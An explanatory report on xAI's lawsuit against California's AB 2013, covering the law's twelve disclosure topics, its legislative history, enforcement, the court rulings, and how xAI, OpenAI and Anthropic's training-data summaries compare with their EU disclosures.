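# xAI's lawsuit against California's AI training data disclosure law

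## The law, the company and the lawsuit

*X.AI LLC v. Bonta* is a federal lawsuit over Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a description of the data used to train their systems. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other material in response to a user's request. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. It asked the court to stop him from enforcing the law.

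AB 2013 requires a developer to post on its website a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to build its AI system. The summary must cover at least twelve topics, including where the data came from and when the developer collected it. The law covers systems released since January 1, 2022, whether free or paid. xAI mainly argues that the law would force it to give away trade secrets, which are information that is valuable because rivals don't have it and that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Whether a list of data sources could be that valuable depends on how training data affects a model.

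### How data becomes a model

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) includes a short lesson for the court on how developers build these systems. It is one party's account, written to win, but the technical outline matches standard practice.

A developer first gathers data, which it can buy as ready-made datasets, license from the owners of archives, compile itself, or draw from other companies' software through application programming interfaces, which let one program request information from another. A dataset may be a simple spreadsheet of addresses or a mix of text, images and audio. Engineers then clean the data by removing duplicates and incomplete entries, such as phone numbers without area codes. They convert what remains into tokens, which are numbers that each stand for a word, a character or a short phrase, because a model works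 by arithmetic and cannot process letters directly.

Pre-training comes next and uses the most data. The model receives a sequence of tokens and calculates which token probably comes next. After "the judge denied the", it might give "motion" a high probability and "sandwich" a very low one. The training program compares that prediction with the token that followed in the source text, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more likely. Repeating this over an enormous amount of material produces a foundation model, a general-purpose system that developers can adapt to many uses. xAI said this takes millions of dollars, thousands of graphics processors and weeks of computing. How well the finished model predicts depends on the quality, variety and quantity of its training data.

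After pre-training alone, a foundation model gives unfiltered and sometimes chaotic answers. Developers therefore fine-tune it on smaller, better datasets that people have labelled or selected for a particular purpose. They also use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model to produce more of the kind that score well. Developers continue this work after release, partly based on how the model responds to real users.

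Two developers with similar hardware and methods can end up with different models because they trained them on different material. xAI gave legal data as an example. Many developers would think to collect court opinions from the courts' own websites. Fewer might use Justia, a free legal information site, or the Government Publishing Office, and a developer could also assemble a private collection of briefs on common legal questions. A model trained on the rarer sources might answer legal questions better than its competitors, but using the model doesn't give anyone a reliable list of its training data.

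xAI argued that three kinds of detail are worth keeping secret. If rivals learned its sources, they would acquire whatever they lacked. The size of its datasets would help them judge how far behind they were and where the gaps lay. Its cleaning methods would show them which data xAI's engineers had found most useful. The company also regards its balance of public and non-public sources, and of text, images and audio, as valuable. It told the court that its employees sign confidentiality agreements and that it restricts access to each dataset by role and project.

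The argument is plausible in general, but its strength in this case depends on how much detail the law requires. A competitor would learn almost nothing from a statement that Grok was trained on "public internet data", but could use the names of the private archives that xAI licensed to seek out the same data. AB 2013 calls for "high-level" disclosure without defining the term, so each side can describe the burden in the way that suits it. The legal-data example concerns what some developers might do, not what xAI did, and the judge later counted that sort of generality against the company.

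### The parties

Musk launched xAI in 2023, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, and the company began developing its own models in March and April of that year. It gave Grok-1 a limited public release in November 2023 and a full one a few months later. Grok-2 followed in August 2024, Grok-3 in February 2025 and Grok-4 in July 2025. xAI released all four models within the period that AB 2013 covers, the first two before California enacted the law.

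The company appears in court papers as X.AI LLC. It owns Grok and the social network X, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). In 2026 it merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and it now also goes by SpaceXAI. Later coverage of the appeal, such as MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), therefore calls the same plaintiff "SpaceX's xAI".

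xAI sued Attorney General Bonta because a private company generally cannot sue a state in federal court. It can instead ask the court to order the official who would enforce an unconstitutional law not to enforce it. AB 2013 contains no penalties or enforcement procedure. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expected the state to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful business practices, probably at the attorney general's discretion.

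xAI wants no money from him. As Goodwin (2026), a law firm, summarised the complaint, the company seeks a declaration that AB 2013 violates the U.S. Constitution and a permanent injunction, an order that would bar enforcement for good.

It makes three claims:

- Under the Fifth Amendment, xAI argues that forced publication would take its trade secrets, which are a form of private property, without just compensation.
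- Under the First Amendment, it argues that California is compelling it to speak.
- Under the Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, it argues that AB 2013 is too vague for a developer to know what it has to publish.

The three claims are independent, so a court could block enforcement against xAI if it accepted any one of them.

### What xAI asked for first

A constitutional case can take years to reach a final judgment, and AB 2013 had applied to xAI since January 1, 2026. On January 16 the company therefore moved for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing the law during the lawsuit. Nearly everything in the case so far, including the appeal, concerns this request.

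The test comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), and federal courts in California apply it routinely. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) restated it in an unrelated case. The party asking for the injunction must show four things:

1. It is likely to succeed on the merits, meaning that it will probably win the underlying legal argument.
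2. It is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order. This is harm that a later victory could not undo, and a published secret is a natural example, since nobody can make it secret again.
3. The balance of equities tips in its favour. The court weighs what the plaintiff would suffer without an injunction against what the other side would suffer with one.
4. An injunction is in the public interest. When the defendant is the government, courts usually consider this together with the balance of equities, because the government's interest is supposed to be the public's.

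In constitutional cases, the parties mostly argue about the first requirement. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held in *Baird v. Bonta* (2023) that a plaintiff who shows a likely constitutional violation will almost always have shown irreparable harm too. xAI cited that decision and divided its motion accordingly. It used about fourteen of the twenty-five pages to argue that it will probably win, and about one page to address the other three requirements.

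Courts in the Ninth Circuit may also grant an injunction to a plaintiff that cannot show it will probably win. The plaintiff must raise "serious questions" about the merits, show that the balance of hardships tips sharply in its favour, and still meet the requirements of irreparable harm and public interest.

Judge Jesus Bernal of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California denied the motion on March 4, 2026, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to succeed on any of its claims. His ruling was an early prediction based on the complaint, the briefs and a thin factual record, so xAI could still win the case. On the free-speech claim, he wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of prevailing but not a likelihood. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the passage. On the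 vagueness claim, he acknowledged that later evidence could change the answer.

Bernal held only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, and did not rule that AB 2013 is constitutional. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) describes the order correctly, but accounts often blur this distinction. MLex's July report on the appeal, for example, described the order as a decision "upholding" the law, which is too strong.

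### Challenging the law for one company or for everyone

A plaintiff can bring a facial challenge, arguing that a law's terms are unconstitutional no matter who has to obey them, or an as-applied challenge, arguing that the law is unconstitutional when used against a particular party in that party's circumstances. If xAI won an as-applied challenge, California could not enforce AB 2013 against xAI in the way the court had ruled unconstitutional, but OpenAI, Google and every other developer would still have to comply unless they won their own cases. If xAI won a facial challenge, the ruling could invalidate the statute itself.

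An as-applied challenge is usually easier because the plaintiff does not have to show that the law is invalid in general, but it does have to prove facts about itself. A company that says a disclosure rule would destroy its trade secrets must show that it has such secrets and that the rule covers them. It cannot rely on difficulties that some other developer might face.

xAI's papers mixed the two. In its motion the company attacked AB 2013 on its face for vagueness, and as applied to xAI on all three grounds. Bernal nonetheless wrote that xAI had been clear that its vagueness challenge was as-applied and not facial, and he declined to rule on hypothetical problems, such as how the law treats systems that a developer licenses from someone else, because xAI had not alleged that it had any. The reading mattered, since a facial challenge would have given xAI more room to argue from the position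 of developers in general.

### Chronology

PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) gives most of the dates from the law's signing to the court's denial. The appeal's filing date comes from *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a guide to the case by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that supports the law.

| Date | Event |
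| --- | --- |
| January 2024 | Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin introduces AB 2013 |
| September 28, 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom signs it |
| December 29, 2025 | xAI sues in the Central District of California |
| December 30, 2025 | xAI posts a limited disclosure of its own |
| January 1, 2026 | AB 2013 takes effect |
| January 16, 2026 | xAI moves for a preliminary injunction |
| February 23, 2026 | Judge Bernal hears argument |
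| March 4, 2026 | Bernal denies the motion |
| March 17, 2026 | xAI appeals to the Ninth Circuit |
| November 18, 2026 | The Ninth Circuit hears the appeal |

The denial came no later than Wednesday, March 4, though some reports date it March 5. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) is time-stamped 23:28 GMT on March 4, which was Wednesday afternoon in California. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) calls the denial a "Thursday order", and Jones Walker also gives March 5.

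The Ninth Circuit had not published a decision as of November 28, according to the November 30 newsletter article *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The judges are deciding only whether xAI should have temporary protection. Bernal has paused the proceedings in his own court until they rule, which also delays gathering evidence on the questions he left open. No court has blocked AB 2013, and developers, including xAI, still have to comply with it.

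## What the law requires developers to publish

California's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) added two sections to the state's Civil Code. Section 3110 defines the terms, and section 3111 contains the duty to publish, the twelve topics and the exemptions.

### Who has to publish, and when

A "developer" is a person, partnership, corporation, or state or local government agency that "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" an AI system for use by members of the public. "Members of the public" excludes a company's affiliates and a hospital's medical staff, so a bank that builds a chatbot only for its subsidiaries does not have to post anything. The law sets no minimum revenue, number of users or amount of computing power. As written, it gives a student who puts a free image generator online the same duty as Google.

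A "substantial modification" is a new version, release or other update that "materially changes" how a generative AI system functions or performs, including through retraining or fine-tuning. A developer that retrains its own model must therefore post again before releasing the update. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model for public use also seems to become a developer, since it "substantially modifies" the system.

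Before the final vote, legislative staff told legislators in an August 2024 analysis that only the original developer would have to disclose, even if someone else fine-tuned the system later. The analysis is included in CalMatters' record of the bill, *AB 2013* (2024). The enacted text has no such limit. It refers to data "used by the developer", so a firm that fine-tunes an open model on medical notes may only have to describe the notes. But the summary must cover the datasets "used in the development" of the system, which could include the original model's data, and the firm may know nothing about that data.

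The duty applies when a system is "publicly available to Californians for use", whether or not they pay. The law doesn't define this phrase. It also doesn't require the developer to be in California or to target Californians, so an online service that accepts users from the state appears to qualify. It is less clear whether a trial with a few invited testers would qualify.

For systems released since January 1, 2022, developers had to post their documentation by January 1, 2026. Since then they have had to post before each new release or substantial modification. Covering older systems is a burden for developers with poor records, and Law360 reported that xAI told the court that finding and cataloguing the information costs more for older models. An earlier version of the bill let developers of systems available before 2025 rely on "information reasonably available" to them and, if they found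 nothing, describe how they had searched. The Senate removed that provision in August 2024 and instead excluded systems from before 2022, so the law makes no exception for a developer that has lost its records for a 2023 model.

The law also defines "training" more broadly than engineers usually do, because it includes testing and validation. If a developer holds back a set of exam questions to measure how well its finished model performs, the developer must include them in its summary even though the model never learned from them.

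Section 3111 exempts three groups of systems:

- Systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure "security and integrity". California's consumer privacy law defines this as detecting security incidents, resisting malicious or fraudulent acts, and protecting people's physical safety.
- Systems whose sole purpose is to operate aircraft in the national airspace.
- Systems that a developer built for national security, military or defense purposes and offers only to a federal entity.

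The law's exemptions are narrow. A general chatbot that some customers use to detect fraud does not qualify, because it also has other purposes. Nor does a model that its developer sells to both the Pentagon and the public. xAI later cited the exemptions as evidence that California favours some kinds of speech over others.

### The twelve topics

The statute lists its topics in no obvious order, so they are easier to compare when grouped by the kind of answer each seems to call for. The numbers below are those used in the statute.

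Six call mainly for a yes or no:

- whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain (5)
- whether the developer bought or licensed them (6)
- whether they include personal information (7)
- whether they include aggregate consumer information, meaning facts about groups of consumers with individual identities removed (8)
- whether the developer cleaned, processed or modified them, and for what purpose (9)
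- whether the developer used synthetic data, which is artificial data generated to resemble real data (12)

Almost any developer that trains on a large collection of web pages will have to answer yes to the question about personal information, because the term covers anything that someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or household. Developers must also say whether they cleaned the data and for what purpose, but not how. xAI counts its cleaning methods among its trade secrets, but on the plain wording a developer could answer "yes, to remove duplicates" without describing how it found them.

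Three topics call for a range or a date:

- the number of data points, for which the law accepts "general ranges", and estimates where a dataset keeps changing (3)
- the period in which the developer collected the data, with a notice if collection continues (10)
- the dates on which it first used the datasets in development (11)

The remaining three need a description:

- the sources or owners of the datasets (1)
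- how the datasets further the system's intended purpose (2)
- the types of data points (4)

For topic 4, developers must describe the types of label in a labelled dataset, but only the "general characteristics" of unlabelled data. A dataset is labelled if someone has marked its contents, for instance by tagging photographs as "cat" or "dog". The law doesn't define "data point", which could mean a document, a sentence or a token.

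The twelve topics are a minimum, since the words "including, but not limited to" introduce the list. Similar words introduce the summary as a whole. xAI relies on this open-ended wording in its vagueness claim. The law also calls for documentation that includes "all of the following" but then names only the high-level summary, apparently because earlier drafts had a second item, a separate disclosure about synthetic data, which legislators later moved into the list as topic 12.

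### A worked example

Suppose an invented developer called Alder released a chatbot in March 2025. It trained the model on three datasets:

- a crawl of 2 billion public web pages
- an archive of 14 million articles, licensed from an equally fictional chain of local newspapers called Ledger West
- 60 million conversations between users and an earlier version of the chatbot

Alder could answer each topic in broad categories or for each dataset separately.

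| Topic | Broad answer | Answer for each dataset | What a rival learns from the detailed answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Sources or owners | Public websites, licensed publishers, users | Crawl: public web. Archive: Ledger West. Chats: Alder's users | The name of the publisher |
| 2. Purpose | To teach language, facts and conversation | Crawl: general language. Archive: local politics. Chats: when to ask a follow-up question | What Alder wanted from each dataset |
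| 3. Number of data points | 1 to 10 billion documents | 2 billion pages, 14 million articles, 60 million chats | The proportions |
| 4. Types of data points | Text, some of it labelled | Crawl: unlabelled. Archive: labels for town and subject. Chats: user ratings | Which labels Alder found worth having |
| 5. Copyright, trademark or patent | Yes | Yes for all three | Nothing |
| 6. Bought or licensed | Some | Archive only | Little beyond topic 1 |
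| 7. Personal information | Yes | Yes for all three | Nothing |
| 8. Aggregate consumer information | Yes | Crawl only, in published surveys | Almost nothing |
| 9. Cleaning and its purpose | Yes, to improve quality | Crawl: to remove duplicates. Archive: to fix scanning errors. Chats: to remove names | Little, since these steps are routine |
| 10. Collection period | Since 2023, ongoing | Crawl: 2023. Archive: September 2024. Chats: since June 2024, ongoing | How recent each dataset is |
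| 11. First use | 2024 to 2025 | Crawl: February 2024. Archive: November 2024. Chats: January 2025 | When each dataset could have begun to affect the model |
| 12. Synthetic data | Yes | Yes (the topic concerns the whole system) | Nothing |

A rival could guess almost everything in the broad answers. It would learn more from the detailed ones, mostly by combining them. A competitor that noticed Alder's chatbot improving at local politics in early 2025 could see that Alder had started using a local news archive a few months earlier, that the articles were labelled by town and subject, and that they made up less than 1 percent of the documents. It could then ask Ledger West for the same licence.

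Nearly all of that comes from topics 1 to 4, with some from the dates. According to Goodwin's summary of the complaint, xAI objected to the same four topics, though on topic 1 it objected only to naming sources more specific than "the Internet writ large". The yes-or-no questions matter much less to the trade-secret dispute.

It is unclear which version of Alder's answers the law requires. The term "high-level", the plural "datasets" and the permission to use ranges all support the broad version. But the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup says a single collective summary is arguably contrary to the law's text and purpose. On topic 1, for example, it says the public learns very little if a developer may list its sources without saying which one supplied which dataset.

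Alder could also compromise by naming Ledger West in one list of sources and giving a single range for everything else. That would hide the proportions and the purpose of the archive but still reveal the name, which may be the most valuable fact in the table. The broad answer to topic 1 is probably the weakest of the twelve, because "licensed publishers" is a category and the law requires "sources or owners".

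### How legislators narrowed the bill

Jacqui Irwin, the Democratic Assembly member who wrote AB 2013, presented it as a consumer law. In her statement in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), she argued that public confidence in AI had not grown as fast as companies' use of it, and that building confidence should start with the choice of training data. Consumers could use the documentation to decide whether they trusted a system, compare it with others, or guard against its shortcomings.

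The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024) also argues that transparency helps people find and reduce bias, deal with false outputs, and identify privacy and copyright problems. It cites *New York Times* reporting that OpenAI, Google and Meta had cut corners to obtain data. The law's aims matter in court because California has to identify the interest that the law serves.

As introduced in January 2024, Irwin's bill covered all AI, including systems that only make predictions or recommendations. It required "a description of each dataset" under five headings, plus a statement about synthetic data. In April she added more requirements, including each dataset's size and purpose, any personal information in it, and how the developer had cleaned the data.

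The Assembly committee's staff then addressed trade secrets directly, warning that even if no single answer was proprietary, the answers together could let competitors infer exactly what data a developer had used. They proposed replacing the description of "each dataset" with a "high-level summary of the datasets", and the committee passed the bill with that change, 8 to 1, on April 30. Legislators thus considered and removed a requirement like the detailed column in Alder's table, which is good evidence that the law doesn't demand that level of detail.

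Later amendments, most of them in the Senate, reduced the detail further:

| Subject | Earlier version | Enacted law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems covered | All AI, of any age | Generative AI released since January 1, 2022 |
| Unit of description | Each dataset | The datasets, in a high-level summary |
| Number of data points | A number, with estimates for changing datasets | General ranges allowed |
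| Types of data | A definition of each category, with formats and sample values | Types of label, or general characteristics |
| Cleaning | A description of it | Whether there was any, and its purpose |
| Merged datasets | Separate disclosures for the originals | No such requirement |
| Dates of use | First and last | First only |

Legislators never added a trade secret exemption to AB 2013. Sokhansanj points out that SB 53, a later California law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, lets developers redact trade secrets from their disclosures. AB 2013 protects trade secrets only by requiring less disclosure. It has no provision that lets a developer omit a required topic, even if any answer, however general, would reveal a trade secret.

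The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition, told the Assembly committee that the bill failed to protect trade secrets, though it did not think legislators intended this. It argued that developers distinguish themselves partly by how well they choose data. The coalition also doubted that the bill would benefit consumers, because training a model on certain data does not guarantee that it will perform well at a given task. TechNet, a technology trade group, and its allies wanted the law to cover only high-risk systems. Chamber of Progress, another industry group, objected that the phrase "but not be limited to" left developers unsure what to publish. xAI later made a similar argument in its lawsuit.

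The supporters wanted the information for different purposes. The Concept Art Association, which represents artists, wanted people to know when AI companies had taken their work. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, hoped that disclosure would expose data that companies had gathered illegally or unethically. The California Labor Federation wrote of training data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". xAI later presented that phrase as the state's view, but Judge Bernal traced it to the Federation in the order that The Volokh Conspiracy excerpted.

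Oakland Privacy also pointed out that engineers could use a highly technical disclosure that ordinary readers would find useless. Legislators did not address this problem, and the bill prescribed no format for either audience.

Opposition to the bill shrank as its scope narrowed. According to the Senate floor analyses that CalMatters reproduces, eleven organisations opposed it in June 2024, including groups for bankers, insurers and title companies. By August 20 the analysts listed only Chamber of Progress, TechNet and the Software & Information Industry Association. The Senate had by then limited the bill to generative AI, which probably excluded most of the models that banks and insurers were worried about, such as those that score applicants for credit or insurance.

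The Assembly first passed the bill 56 to 8 in May. The final votes were 38 to 0 in the Senate and 75 to 0 in the Assembly, according to the Transparency Coalition's *California approves Training Data Transparency Act, now on Gov. Newsom's desk*. The coalition is an advocacy group whose founders testified for the bill and suggested changes to its wording.

### Penalties and enforcement

AB 2013 sets no penalty, names no enforcing agency, and gives nobody an express right to sue. Staff for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected enforcement under the Unfair Competition Law, as Sokhansanj later did. That law, as quoted by the California Attorney General, prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, so a company that breaks another statute in the course of business can also violate the Unfair Competition Law. In an AB 2013 case, the unlawful practice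 would be offering a generative AI system to Californians without the required documentation.

The civil penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 17206*. It can be recovered only through a lawsuit in the name of the people of California, which the attorney general and some local prosecutors can bring.

AB 2013 doesn't specify how to count violations, so a developer's maximum penalty depends on how a court counts them. If xAI had posted nothing and a court counted one violation each for Grok-1, Grok-2, Grok-3 and Grok-4, the maximum would be $10,000. If the court instead counted one for each Californian who used an undocumented model, 100,000 users would bring the maximum to $250 million.

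A court can also order a developer to publish. Intentionally violating an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law carries a higher penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 17207*. A developer that refused to comply for a year would owe up to $2.19 million. For a large developer, the order would probably matter more than the money, because it could settle how much detail the summary needs.

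Legislative staff classed AB 2013 as having no fiscal effect, so no fiscal committee examined the cost of enforcing it.

Private lawsuits are possible but difficult. The industry coalition asked legislators to rule them out, but the Assembly committee's staff saw no need to. Under the Unfair Competition Law, as restated by the California Legislature (2021), a private person can sue only if they were injured and lost money or property because of the unfair practice. A successful plaintiff can obtain only restitution and an injunction, according to the California Attorney General's *Elder Abuse Laws (Civil - Private Actions)*, which covers the same statute in another setting. A photographer who suspected that a developer had trained on her pictures would have to show that the missing summary, not the training, had cost her money.

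## What developers have published and whether xAI faces enforcement

If California enforced AB 2013 against a developer, the main evidence would be the summary on that developer's website. xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have each posted one. All three are short and general, and none names a dataset.

### xAI's disclosure

On December 30, 2025, the day after it sued, xAI (2025) put its summary at the end of its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, a document about catastrophic risks that it publishes to comply with SB 53. The summary fills about a page. It covers the twelve topics in the statute's order, with one paragraph for each, and most paragraphs are a single sentence.

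xAI wrote that it trains Grok on publicly available internet data, data that third parties produced for it, data from users and contractors, and data it generated itself. It said it did not train Grok-1 on user data. It put the size of its datasets at "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens".

Two of xAI's answers don't answer the question. On topic 4, the types of data points, xAI repeated its sentence about sources and added a list of training methods. The summary doesn't show whether Grok learned from text alone or also from images, audio and video. On topic 5, whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, xAI answered that it uses public-domain data and data that it has "the necessary rights to use". The second category could include books it licensed, or books it copied without permission because it believes copyright law allows this.

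xAI was more specific about dates. It listed when training began for eight models, from Grok-1 in about August 2023 to Grok 4.1 in about May 2025. The law requires the dates on which the developer first used the datasets, which is slightly different, since a developer can add a dataset months after training starts.

xAI put its summary where it is easy to miss. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), dated January 16, discusses the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic and says that other developers had published nothing, though xAI's had been online for two weeks. The California summary may since have become harder to find, because xAI (2026) left it out of the new edition of the framework, effective June 30. At the end of November, Popular AI was still linking to the December document as xAI's disclosure under AB 2013.

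The latest model that document covers is Grok 4.1. xAI has since released Grok 4.5, Grok 4.6 and a new voice model, and AB 2013 requires documentation before each new release. Unless xAI has posted a newer summary elsewhere, it has not documented these models.

### How the three summaries compare

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is even shorter, covering all of the company's systems in fewer than 300 words. Anthropic addressed the topics one by one, with some explanation of each. The most detailed critique of Anthropic's document is Johnston's essay *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, in the newsletter Model Republic.

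| Topic | xAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sources | Public internet, third parties, users, contractors, own data | Public data, partners, users, human trainers and researchers | Public internet (through its own crawler), third parties, users, human evaluators |
| Named datasets | None | None | None |
| Size | Trillions to tens of trillions of tokens | Trillions of tokens | Billions of tokens |
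| Types of data | Not given | Text, images, audio, audiovisual | Text, images, human preferences, safety and adversarial data |
| Copyright | Public-domain data and data it has the "rights to use" | Some data may be under copyright | Some data may be under third-party rights |
| Personal information | May be present "incidentally" | May be present, with steps to reduce it | Present "incidentally" in internet data |
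| Collection period | Since March 2023, ongoing | Since about 2018, ongoing | Varies by model, with a reference to each model's documentation |
| First use | Start of training for eight models | 2021 | No date |
| Synthetic data | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These answers show that all three companies use public web pages, material from their own users and synthetic data, which people who follow the industry already knew. The summaries don't reveal which publishers sold data, how much of each kind the companies used, or how the data changed from one model to the next.

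Anthropic's figure of "billions" for the size of its training data is implausibly low. Johnston estimates that it understates the total by four to six orders of magnitude, noting that Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Anthropic has since said that the training text for a newer model, Claude Opus 5, exceeds 10 trillion tokens. AB 2013 allows developers to give a range, but a range that excludes the true number misinforms the public.

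Johnston found other gaps in Anthropic's summary. Anthropic refers readers to each model's documentation for collection dates, but he found none in the document for Claude Opus 4.7, the latest public model when he wrote. Anthropic also wrote that its datasets may include aggregate consumer information to the extent that it is present in what the company collected, which would be true of any dataset. The summary doesn't mention the physical books that Anthropic bought and scanned, or the pirated ones that came to light in copyright litigation.

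Johnston suspects that Claude wrote the document, partly because a detection tool classed all of it as AI-generated. Its gaps matter just as much whoever wrote it. He concludes that Anthropic falls short of the statute's minimum, but that its summary may be the best of the three. That ranking seems fair on length and explanation, though xAI's dates are better.

Anthropic's AB 2013 summary added little to what outsiders could already find. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* is part of the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates AI companies on how much they disclose. It noted that Anthropic's privacy documentation did not specify which sources were relevant to Claude 4. The AB 2013 summary doesn't identify them either.

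Some smaller companies have posted disclosures too. QuillBot, which makes a writing assistant, published *AI Models and Training Data*, a set of questions and answers that cites section 3111.

### The European Union's form

The companies have published more detail in Europe. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks) in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. California lets developers choose the format, but the European Commission requires them to use a form it wrote.

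The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains what goes into it. On several points the form requires more than AB 2013:

- the amount of text, images, audio and video separately, each in one of three size bands
- the names of large public datasets
- the names of the developer's crawlers, which are programs that visit and copy web pages, and the period in which they collected data
- a list of the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped (for small and medium-sized companies, the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower)
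- the AI models that generated any synthetic data, if those models are on the market
- what the developer did to respect website owners' refusals and to remove illegal content

AB 2013 requires more than the EU form on other points. The EU form has no field for the purpose of each dataset, the date of first use, or whether the data includes personal information.

The two laws also treat licensed material differently. In the EU, a developer only has to state whether it licensed data from rightsholders and what kinds of data, such as text or images. It has to name other private datasets only if they are already publicly known. Alder, the invented developer from the worked example, could therefore complete the form without naming Ledger West. The Commission says it varied the level of detail by type of source to protect trade secrets. California's law covers "sources or owners" without that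 distinction, so as written it is stricter about the information developers most want to keep private.

The size bands reveal very little. For text, a developer picks less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compared eleven entries in July 2026 and found six in the top band. Those six included Google's Gemini 3 Pro and SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than most frontier models have.

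The obligation began on August 2, 2025 for new models, and older ones have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, compared with $2,500 per violation in California.

### What the companies published in Europe

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search had found only five EU summaries by January 12, 2026, none from a major provider. xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have each published at least one since then.

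xAI's first was xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), dated July 8. A second version followed on August 12 to cover Grok 4.6, which xAI made by training Grok 4.5 further. It appeared under the company's new legal name as SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). The table compares it with OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5.

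| Point | xAI, Grok 4.6 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | More than 10 trillion tokens | Same | Same |
| Images | More than 1 billion | Same | Same |
| Audio and video | More than 1 million hours of each | Same | None |
| Named public datasets | None | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, plus unnamed datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Crawler | xAI Web Crawler | GPTBot | ClaudeBot |
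| Crawling period | January 2024 to June 2026 | About March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 |
| Web domains | X, and otherwise categories | Categories | Categories |
| Licensed from rightsholders | Yes, text and images | "Other", with a description of its partnerships | Yes, text and images |
| Source of synthetic data | Its own models, including Grok 4.3 | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and others | Language, speech and vision models, none of them named |

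xAI gave noticeably more here than in California. It stated the kinds of data it uses, which its AB 2013 summary omits. In August it also named X as a source of posts, images and video, where the July version had only "social media", and disclosed that it had trained Grok 4.6 on anonymised records of how people work in Cursor, a coding tool.

In the form's field for other sources, Anthropic wrote that part of its data comes from "acquired physical texts". This probably refers to the scanned books that Johnston noticed were missing from the company's California summary.

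The dates in OpenAI's two documents are hard to reconcile. In California it wrote that it began collecting data in around 2018, but in Europe it gave a crawling period that starts in March 2013, before the company existed. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in either document, but it may have counted pages collected earlier by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web.

None of the three companies supplied the list of domains that the Commission describes. OpenAI referred to academic and patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals", and xAI's July version gives nearly the same categories. Anthropic said its data includes sites ending in .com, .org and .net. The form labels this field a "summary" of the most relevant domain names, which may be how the companies justify answering in categories.

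Maynard reports the highest size bands for Google and Meta in all four kinds of data. Meta answered yes to all six questions about types of source. Google answered only three, so it is unclear, for example, whether it used licensed or private data.

The research group behind the January search, based at Trinity College Dublin, now grades the summaries it finds. Its method breaks the form into eight sections and applies 242 questions in total. Blankvoort and colleagues derive a transparency score from how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information is, and a usefulness score from how easily people can obtain and understand it. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives the results:

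| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |

xAI, the only one of these companies that is suing over AB 2013, thus does about as well as its competitors, or slightly better on usefulness. Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative show that a developer can fill in the form properly, but both build open models from public data and have fewer secrets to protect. The grades also can't settle whether the answers are true. As Maynard notes, every figure is self-reported and unaudited.

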